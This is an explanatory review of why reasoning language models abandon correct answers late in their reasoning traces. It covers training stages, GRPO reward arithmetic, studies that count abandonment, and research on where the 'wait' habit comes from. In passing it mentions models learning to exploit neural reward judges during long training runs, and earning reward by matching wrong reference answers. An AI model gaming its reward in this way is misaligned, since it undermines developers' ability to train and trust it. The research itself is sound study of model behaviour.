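# Why reasoning models abandon correct answers: causes in training and remedies

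## What are reasoning models, and how are they trained?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before giving a final answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace. Traces can be very long, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, let one of its models write up to 65,536 tokens (words or fragments of words) per answer during training. OpenAI's o1 drew wide attention to reasoning models in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with its weights open to anyone. According to *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models built in R1's style, it became the benchmark for later reasoning models.

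Long reasoning generally helps models with mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps. But it also gives a model the chance to reach the right answer, continue reasoning, and end with a wrong one. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this failure, most of which involve training.

In an invented example of this failure, a model is asked how many posts a straight fence has if it is 20 metres long, with a post at each end and one every 5 metres in between. The model writes the following (line numbers added for reference).

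> 1. The posts are 5 metres apart, so there are 20 ÷ 5 = 4 gaps.
> 2. Four gaps need five posts. The answer is 5.
> 3. Wait, let me check. The posts stand at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. That makes 5.
> 4. But the post at 0 is only where the fence begins, so maybe it shouldn't count. That leaves 4.
>
> Final answer: 4

Lines 1 and 2 are the first correct solution, the part of the trace up to where the correct answer first appears. Everything after that is rechecking, which is later reasoning that verifies, repeats or reconsiders a first candidate answer. "Wait, let me check" is a reflection marker, a phrase that announces a reconsideration. Line 3 is redundant rechecking because it leaves the answer at 5. Line 4 changes the answer to 4, which the model submits. This is abandonment, which means reaching the correct answer within a trace and then finishing with a wrong one.

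### Wasted words and lost answers

If the model had stopped after line 3, it would have wasted about twenty words but still got the problem right. Line 4 is no longer than line 3, but it makes the final answer wrong. "Overthinking" refers to any reasoning that continues after the correct answer, so it covers both redundant steps and steps that replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers often don't separate the two. For example, Yue and colleagues describe overthinking as unnecessarily long or redundant reasoning that raises cost and delay and can "even" lower accuracy.

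Much of the work on overthinking measures the length of traces. What Yue and colleagues call efficient reasoning aims to shorten traces while preserving accuracy, and a method could do that by deleting thousands of passages like line 3 and none like line 4. A shorter trace is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a model abandons fewer correct answers.

Rechecking can also correct mistakes. If line 2 had said 4, a check like the one in line 3 would have fixed it. But most rechecking seems to be redundant. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which reflection mostly confirms the existing answer and rarely changes it. How often models abandon a correct answer has to be measured.

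### From raw text to reasoning traces

Developers train a reasoning model in stages, each starting from the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that the previous stage produced. Few developers publish the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The team also released the data, the intermediate versions and the finished models, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example. It is also fairly typical of the models researchers study. Most controlled studies of overthinking use open models of this size or smaller, and most use mathematics, so their results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

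Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most computing power. The model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. The later stages train on a better selection of text.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and defines it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than the fine-tuning that follows, on more specialised data mixed with some general text. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers usually lower the learning rate quickly during this phase, so that each successive example changes the parameters less and they stabilise.

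Mid-training is a small stage with large effects. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of its pretraining total, and the 7-billion-parameter model's combined mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. About 8% of those tokens were reasoning traces written by other models. Some of the traces came from a set that Ettinger and colleagues built by prompting two OpenAI models to write out reasoning that exercised particular skills, including evaluation and backtracking. In a small trial run, adding this set raised one mathematics score by about 14 points over a baseline already rich in mathematics and code. A further stage of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model could handle at once to about 65,000 tokens, which long traces need.

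This training produces a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been trained specifically to think a problem through before answering.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces teaches the model that format. Each training example consists of a problem, a full trace and a final answer, and the model learns to reproduce the trace token by token. Training minimises the sum of −log p(token | problem, earlier tokens) over the example's tokens, so the loss is small when the model gives high probability to each next token in the example. The loss is calculated the same way whether or not a step helped solve the problem, so if the example contains "wait", the model is trained to predict "wait" at that point.

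Where another model wrote the traces, the procedure is called distillation: training one model on text, here reasoning traces, written by another. It is cheap and it works well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used traces from their large model to train several smaller ones, which then outperformed the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models. (By this definition the traces in Olmo 3's mid-training mix are distillation too, only earlier and more diluted.)

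Some developers then add a round of preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Olmo 3's training included this step. The next stage is reinforcement learning.

### Rewards for the final answer

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. It writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct answer. Training then makes the successful rollouts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. A score based only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward, and it is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

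For mathematics, Guo and colleagues had the model put its final answer in a fixed form, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. For programming problems, they ran the code against test cases. They added a second reward, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the proper markers, but set no conditions on what the reasoning contained. They did not use a neural network to judge final answers or intermediate steps, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

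The fence trace would score 0 under this scheme, but it would score 1 if it ended at line 2 or line 3.

DeepSeek trained two models this way, and the difference between them comes up in much of the later research. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, an approach called zero-RL. They hypothesized that human-written patterns of reasoning might limit the model's exploration. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard secondary-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

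For DeepSeek-R1 itself, they therefore began by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces, which they call cold-start data. They then applied reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on a broader mixture of data, and a second round of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is now the dominant recipe, according to Hu and colleagues.

A model fine-tuned on reasoning traces may have copied its rechecking from them. A zero-RL model skips that fine-tuning stage, which is what "zero" refers to. The reward could have produced its rechecking, but the model may well have learned the habit from traces it saw before RL. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in their pretraining data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that their base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues also trained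 zero-RL versions of Olmo 3, starting from a base model already trained on some 8 billion tokens of traces.

### How GRPO scores a rollout

The reward has to become an instruction to change the model, and the usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO does away with that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. The result of the comparison is the advantage, the number saying how strongly training should make a rollout more or less likely:

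advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model produces four rollouts for the fence problem, three of them ending in the right answer.

| Rollout | What happens in the trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches 5 and stops | 5 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Reaches 5, rechecks, keeps 5 | 5 | 1 | +0.58 |
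| C | Reaches 4, rechecks, corrects it to 5 | 5 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | Reaches 5, rechecks, changes it to 4 | 4 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for each of the three correct rollouts and 0.5625 for the wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. A correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = +0.58, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = −1.73. Training raises the probability of the tokens in A, B and C and lowers the probability of those in D, with a limit on how much any single update can change them.

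Every token in a rollout receives the same number. In rollout D, the two lines that solved the problem get −1.73, and so does the line that abandoned the solution. In rollout B, the needless check gets +0.58, the same as the arithmetic. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Own Solutions* that uniform credit cannot identify which tokens caused success or failure, and that a response with a correct final answer may still contain redundant steps or mistakes that the model later recovered from. The formula alone does not show whether uniform credit teaches models to recheck needlessly.

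*DeepSeekMath* also describes an alternative, process supervision, in which a separate model scores every step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point onward. This could mark down line 4 without marking down line 2, but only if the separate model scores steps accurately and the model in training can't learn to get high scores for bad steps.

The rarer an outcome is in the group, the larger its advantage is in magnitude. If a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Guo and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem. With 15 correct and one wrong, each correct rollout gets +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87, so if the model abandons a correct answer in just one rollout on an easy problem, training penalizes that rollout heavily.

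*F-GRPO* (2026) points out that when all the rewards in a group are identical, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens whether the rollouts are all wrong or all right. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 99 attempts out of a hundred and abandons the correct answer in the other one. The chance that 16 independent rollouts all succeed is 0.99 to the sixteenth power, or about 85%. In most groups, then, the reward neither corrects the occasional abandonment nor discourages redundant rechecking.

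### Candidate causes

Researchers have suggested causes at nearly all of these stages. The traces that a model imitates may be full of needless rechecking. Outcome rewards may reinforce this habit because they credit every step of a successful rollout equally, and the arithmetic of some reinforcement learning algorithms may favour longer responses. Training on hard problems may build habits that hurt performance on easy ones. Some training problems have wrong reference answers, so a model can earn a reward by abandoning the right answer, and a memorised or guessed answer may override sound reasoning. Models may also be poor judges of their own work. Hu and colleagues describe models that keep going because they fail to recognise a correct answer once they have reached it, or cannot reliably validate their intermediate conclusions.

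## How often do they reach a right answer and then abandon it?

In the most careful count so far, small open models abandoned a correct answer in about 2–4% of traces on competition mathematics. Another team reported rates as high as 33%. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the teams decided that a model had "reached" an answer.

To find the answers a model reaches along the way, researchers can collect those it states in its trace, or cut the trace off at many points and force the model to answer at each one. In the fence trace, the stated answers are 5, 5 and 4, in lines 2, 3 and 4. Forcing also produces an answer after line 1, where the model has written only that there are 4 gaps. That answer might be 5 or 4.

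### Counting stated answers

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined the answers that models stated in their reasoning traces. They ran eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 rollouts from each model. A separate language model read every trace line by line and recorded each line that answered the question or came within one trivial step of doing so. (If the question asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, a line giving the fraction counts.) A rule-based program then marked these candidates right or wrong, so the language model didn't have to solve the problems. Human annotators checked 426 candidates from 100 rollouts and accepted 94% of them.

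Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer, whether right or wrong. Usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The rest changed a right answer to a wrong one or one wrong answer to another. The team plots the right-to-wrong share but gives no number, so it can safely be put only at under 10% of reflections.

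Even an exact number would not give the rate of abandonment, because a trace with six candidates contains five reflections, and a trace that goes from right to wrong and back to right contains a reversal but ends correctly. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does track abandonment in stated answers, under the name "answer drift".

Comparing first and final answers shows the net effect of rechecking. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the final answer was more accurate than the first candidate for all eight models, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. That gain is the share of rollouts where a wrong first answer was corrected minus the share where a correct one was abandoned, so a gain of 3 points could mean 3% corrected and none abandoned, or 10% corrected and 7% abandoned. Accuracy fell in three of the forty pairings of model and benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from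 53.3% to 52.1% on AIME 2024. Over 960 rollouts, it abandoned about a dozen more correct first answers than it corrected wrong ones, so it abandoned a correct first answer in at least 1.2% of them.

*REIN* (2026) reports changes in both directions, though for a system trained specifically to reflect on a draft answer and abstain when the draft looks unreliable. Of 2,454 correct drafts, 22 became wrong (0.9%), while 82 of 747 wrong drafts became right (11.0%). A wrong draft was about twelve times as likely to become right as a correct one was to become wrong, but the net gain was only 60 answers out of 3,201 because there were far fewer wrong drafts than correct ones.

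Rechecking helps a little on average but uses many more tokens. Magistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, used an average of 9,465 tokens to reach its first candidate answer and another 6,477 after it, for a gain of 3 points. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop another model, Qwen3-8B, at its first candidate, they saved 29.9% of its tokens and lost 3.8 points of accuracy. *FoE*, by Jiang, Dong and colleagues, makes a stronger claim, that the first solution in a trace is the best one and that later alternatives may do harm. Later solutions can do harm, but Kang and colleagues found that they helped slightly more than they hurt on average.

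Most models recheck more on easier problems. Six of the eight models stated more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, than on either year's AIME. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Magistral Small stated 9.3 on MATH-500 and about 4 on AIME. On MATH-500 it also spent more tokens after its first candidate (5,936) than before it (3,547). Training on hard problems is one possible explanation for this pattern.

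Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that training improved the first answer much more than the checking that followed. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution from rechecking rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Their fine-tuning experiment had a similar result.

### Forcing an answer at every step

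In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let a model finish its reasoning trace, then split the trace at its line breaks. They took every prefix, from the empty one with no reasoning up to the full trace. To each prefix they added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box, which the model then filled in.

Harmful overthinking means that at least one prefix of a reasoning trace yields the correct answer, but the complete trace ends with a wrong one. The harmful rate H is the share of all questions where this happens. H can include cases where the model never wrote down the correct answer, so it covers more than the abandonment of stated answers.

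Most of their experiments used models that read images as well as text. The table gives H as a percentage for five of these models on four benchmarks: AI2D (diagrams), VMCBench and MMStar (general questions about images) and MathVista (mathematics with pictures).

| Model | AI2D | VMCBench | MMStar | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
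| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| R1-VL | 7.8 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 14.2 |

Rates were higher on harder problems. R1-VL's rate was 15.7% on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, and 23.3% on MathVision, which is harder still.

The two language-only models tested did worse. The next table shows results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and on AIME 2025. "Best stop" is the accuracy the model would have had if every trace had ended at its first correct prefix.

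| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Best stop | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Apart from rounding, H is always the best-stop accuracy minus the full-trace accuracy. This follows from the definitions: the best stop rescues exactly those questions that had a correct prefix and a wrong ending. The large gains from perfect stopping are therefore the harmful rate over again, and add no separate evidence of harm. Taken at face value, the table implies that half of Qwen3's wrong answers on GPQA, and four-fifths of those on AIME, came after a point where the model could have answered correctly. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the second fraction is shaky.)

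The harmful rate was 24% on free-form questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. Caldarella and colleagues take this as evidence against luck, because a model whose answers fluctuated at random would land on the right one more often when it had only a few options. That is reasonable, but the two formats used different questions. The harmful rate can't exceed the share of final answers that are wrong, so if the free-form questions were harder, their rate could go higher.

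The team had another model compare the last correct prefix with the finished trace in 4,842 harmful cases from the image benchmarks. It sorted the errors into misreadings of the image, miscalculations and a broad "logical" class, which includes contradictions and changes of answer without new evidence. Miscalculation was not the largest class for any model on any benchmark. Misreadings reached 73.8% for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision, and logical errors reached 70.9% for R1-VL on MathVerse. In one logical case, the model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring even though it had written that herring would increase.

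Stopping early didn't solve the problem. Caldarella and colleagues ended a trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the reported harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Waiting for two cut the average trace to 5.1 steps, with accuracy at 63.2% and the harmful rate at 14.1%. Both versions of the rule lost more right answers than they saved, and the team concludes that shortening traces removes waste but not harm.

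The accuracy figures support that conclusion better than the harmful rates do. Accuracy plus the harmful rate (H) should equal the share of questions with at least one correct prefix. That sum is 76.6% for full traces and 82.7% for the five-step rule. Cutting a trace can't create new correct prefixes, so the reported rise can't be right unless the traces or the questions differed between the runs.

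### Why one count gives 3% and another 33%

A forced answer is the one the model would give if interrupted, and it may be a guess. Suppose a model picks at random among four options at each of ten prefixes, the last being the complete trace. The chance that its final answer is wrong is 0.75, and the chance that at least one of the nine earlier guesses was right is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 0.92. Its harmful rate would be 0.75 × 0.92, or about 69%, even though it never had a solution to abandon.

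Real models are much steadier than that, but their answers do change briefly. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models in the Qwen3 family give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they found about three brief flips per trace, in which the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. They filter out these flips by ignoring a new answer until it has persisted for several steps. Caldarella and colleagues' definition of harmful overthinking has no such requirement, so it includes a long, mistaken trace in which the correct answer appears only once and briefly. Lucky guesses matter less on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, though a model weighing several candidates may still pass through the right one.

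Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, also forced answers, but only once every 512 tokens. They counted a trace if a forced answer within its first 2,048 tokens was correct and the final answer was wrong. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the harder levels of MATH-500, this happened in 100 of 2,936 traces, or 3.4%. Five other small models had rates between 1.9% and 3.4%. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why these rates are so far below 33%, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model got under half of OlympiadBench right and its rate there was still only 3.8%.

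In a matched set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found 5 cases when they probed every 1,024 or 512 tokens and 7 when they probed every 256. Their usual spacing can miss a correct answer that lasts only a few hundred tokens, and their cutoff excludes any first reached after token 2,048, so the 3.4% figure is probably somewhat low as well.

In their best experiment, they took 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the right answer when forced to answer, and sampled four new continuations from each. They included points regardless of how the original trace ended, so the sample was not limited to known failures. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. But at the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept it, compared with 98.0% at the other points.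 Abandonment clusters in particular problems, with ten problems producing 40% of all the cases in the larger sample.

Forced answers can also be wrong when the reasoning is sound. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence announcing an earlier error and presenting a false answer as the correct one. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, which is almost the same as without the insertion. Stopping the model there and accepting its forced answer would therefore have lost many correct answers.

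Perfect stopping, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the related 7-billion-parameter model. None of the 44 practical stopping rules tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also weaken a common piece of indirect evidence for abandonment, the fall in accuracy as traces grow longer. Among the smaller model's traces still unfinished at each length, the accuracy of forced answers was 8.3 points lower at 4,096 tokens than at 2,048. But when they followed the same traces over that stretch, accuracy rose by 8.5 points. The overall figure fell because the easy problems had finished early, leaving the hard ones. A similar effect may explain Caldarella and colleagues' finding that, about 100 steps after a first correct prefix, the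 chance of still being correct is only around 20%, since traces that run on for so long are unlikely to be typical.

### Beyond mathematics problems

There is little evidence from large commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes runs in which the model kept revising a working solution and introduced bugs late in its submission. An automated comparison of the company's tests of autonomous research and engineering flagged the behaviour. The model wasn't forced to give an answer, so this observation doesn't share the weakness of the prefix experiments. However, Anthropic doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred, and revising a program is different from rechecking a sum.

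In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people annotate models' answers to questions that require facts from several documents. Across six models, the most persistent fault was consulting more documents than the question needed, sometimes after the model had completed every necessary step. Their categories cover these extra steps but not whether the model abandoned a right answer.

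A causal account has to explain why models recheck so much, especially on easy problems, when the average gain is only a few points. It also has to explain reversals, which are much rarer. A general habit of rechecking can't explain them alone, because the same model keeps its answer almost every time on most problems and abandons it about half the time on a few.

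## Where does the habit of writing "wait" come from?

In January 2025, researchers at DeepSeek believed a model had developed the habit of writing "wait" by itself. The word suddenly became more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces partway through training. *DeepSeek-R1* shows an intermediate version of the model working on an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides, gets a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back to the original equation. R1-Zero had not been fine-tuned on reasoning traces, so the team concluded that the right incentives were enough for a model to develop advanced problem-solving strategies on its own.

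Other researchers soon disputed this reading of the "aha moment". Fixing the habit may require changing the training data or the reward, depending on which one causes it. Most of the evidence now points to the data. Models usually learn to write "wait" before reinforcement learning, which can then make the word more common, leave its frequency unchanged or remove it.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

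Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek had turned into R1-Zero. They found that the base model already reflected on its work. In one response, to a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but on nearly half of the questions Liu and colleagues examined, its responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

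Attempts to reproduce R1-Zero on smaller models had raised similar doubts. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one attempt where the model reflected at the start of training, and another where the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the "wait, wait" tone.

Researchers at the company Essential AI studied an even earlier stage of training in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using partly trained versions of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They planted small errors in correct worked solutions, leading to wrong answers, then added "Wait," at the end and let the model continue. They tested 40 checkpoints (versions saved at different points in pretraining) on six datasets. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, the model recovered from at least one planted error. It recovered from at least one of its own errors in 154 of 240. One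 recovery is a low bar, and the researchers had supplied the "Wait," themselves. They also varied the prompt on one set of mathematics problems. When a checkpoint responded to "Wait," by acknowledging a mistake, it did about as well as when the prompt said there was one. Otherwise, it did no better than with nothing added.

Without such help, base models may hardly reflect at all. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found reflection in only 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses to MATH-500. The rate rose to 18.6% when the model was given reasoning that stopped just before a reflection, taken from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a version fine-tuned on R1's traces. The fine-tuned version itself reflected in almost every response.

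The best early experiment on what a model needs before reinforcement learning comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of the same size identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. The team looked for four habits in the models' responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before training, especially the first two, while Llama largely lacked them.

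Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples that showed the habits, and after reinforcement learning it matched Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples padded with placeholder text brought no improvement, so length alone didn't explain the gain. Continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the habits also worked, while a control set without them helped little. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

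All of this is about behaviour, and a model can check its work without writing "wait". Liu and colleagues left the word out of their keyword count because it produced too many false positives.

### Following the word through training

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled responses, mostly to MATH-500, counted the word in every spelling, and divided the count by the number of tokens. Their records cover 120 models. They treat a model as not using the word if it appears fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens (once in 20,000).

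Four models that started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, show the contrast well. The base itself almost never writes "wait".

| Model | Training after the base | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Zero-RL | 83.8% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
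| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, and it was the most accurate of the four.

Kou and colleagues counted 18 zero-RL runs starting from nine base models that didn't use "wait". The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. Part of that gain probably came from the models learning to answer in the expected form. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model, for instance, scored 10.8% with that project's prompt and 35.8% with another. Still, all but the smallest of the 18 models finished above 70%, so they could become good at these problems without the word. In the team's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" also stayed at essentially zero, so these phrases didn't replace "wait".

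After some models scored far below their published accuracy, the team decided to exclude runs whose results it couldn't reproduce. This rule could have affected the count, but without it the count is 22 of 23, so the exclusions made little difference.

The one exception is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens. Most of the later uses were real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included a larger share of reasoning and synthetic text, though it isn't clear whether that text included reasoning traces. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, trained with the same recipe, stayed just under the threshold, at 0.04 per 1,000.

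By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on traces adopted "wait", although their base models didn't use it. The exception, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, writes it 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and starts sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The cut-off for counting a model as using the word was 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens for the fine-tuned models and 0.05 for the zero-RL runs. Applying the same cut-off to both groups makes the contrast slightly stronger. The word appears in 1 of 18 zero-RL models and all 14 fine-tuned models at 0.05, and in no zero-RL models and 13 fine-tuned models at 0.5.

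In Olmo 3, "wait" became common before any fine-tuning. It appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining, 4.03 times after mid-training and 4.94 times in the finished base model. The developers also added reasoning traces to the data during mid-training. The timing is consistent with the traces causing the increase, but that stage changed much else as well, and nobody has repeated it without them. Some of the new occurrences may not be reflection, since human annotators judged only 15 of 27 to be reflective, but the hundredfold increase would still be large if halved.

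Two other base models with reasoning data in their pretraining, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, also write "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens. All four of the newer Qwen3.5 base models write it less often, between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens. A zero-RL run that starts from one of these models can't show whether reinforcement learning alone would have produced the word.

A model can be able to recover from errors without having the habit of writing "wait". Olmo 2 checkpoints recovered from planted errors when Essential AI supplied the word, but Kou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model wrote it only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. Its fine-tuned versions, which had no training on long reasoning traces, never wrote it.

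### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited "wait"

Once a model already writes "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it does so depends on the training recipe. The table gives the word's rate per 1,000 tokens before and after this training.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B base (RL-Zero) | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B base (RL-Zero) | 4.95 | 6.62 |
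| Olmo 3 7B, after fine-tuning and preference tuning | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, after fine-tuning and preference tuning | 4.52 | 4.23 |
| MiMo-7B, after fine-tuning | 3.77 | 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seeded with "Wait," | 7.52 | 0 |

The RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 had the largest increase in its use of "wait", which peaked at 17.0 times per 1,000 tokens before falling. The size of the increase depends heavily on how researchers sample the responses. With less random sampling, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit.

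The model also used the word differently after training. Sentences that began with "wait" shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and chains such as "Wait, wait" became more common. On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, the number of uses rose from 10 to 36 in traces of roughly similar length. The base model had used the word to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"). The final model also used it for redundant rechecking, restating values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

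Reinforcement learning doesn't always make "wait" more frequent, even when it starts from the same base model. Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the developers' own run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. A second run by Kou and colleagues, with a small penalty, ended at 0.97 times, or 1.13 counting only finished responses, and they treat that result as undetermined. The two recipes also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't identify what raises the rate. The outcome reward is a plausible contributor, because GRPO gives every token in a successful rollout the same credit.

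Kou and colleagues say in summary that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning changes the frequency of "wait" very little. That is true of both Olmo models, but MiMo's rate rose by about three-quarters.

The last row of the table shows an experiment in which Kou and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write "wait". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use the word, on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on the same traces with the word deleted left the rate at 0.03, which is direct evidence that a model can pick up the habit by copying traces. They expected reinforcement learning to make the word more frequent, but after 400 steps it appeared zero times in 3.1 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

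"Wait" also vanished when the team raised the length limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192 and counted only finished responses. The lower limit could have explained the loss, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached it and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter ones. When the traces used "Next," instead of "wait", reinforcement learning removed about 88% of those openers. So training seems to remove openers that a model has learned from a few hundred examples, and to remove "wait" more thoroughly than a neutral word. The fine-tuned model may never have learned to follow "wait" with a useful check, in which case using the word would have done little to increase its reward.

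### Does "wait" signal a real mistake?

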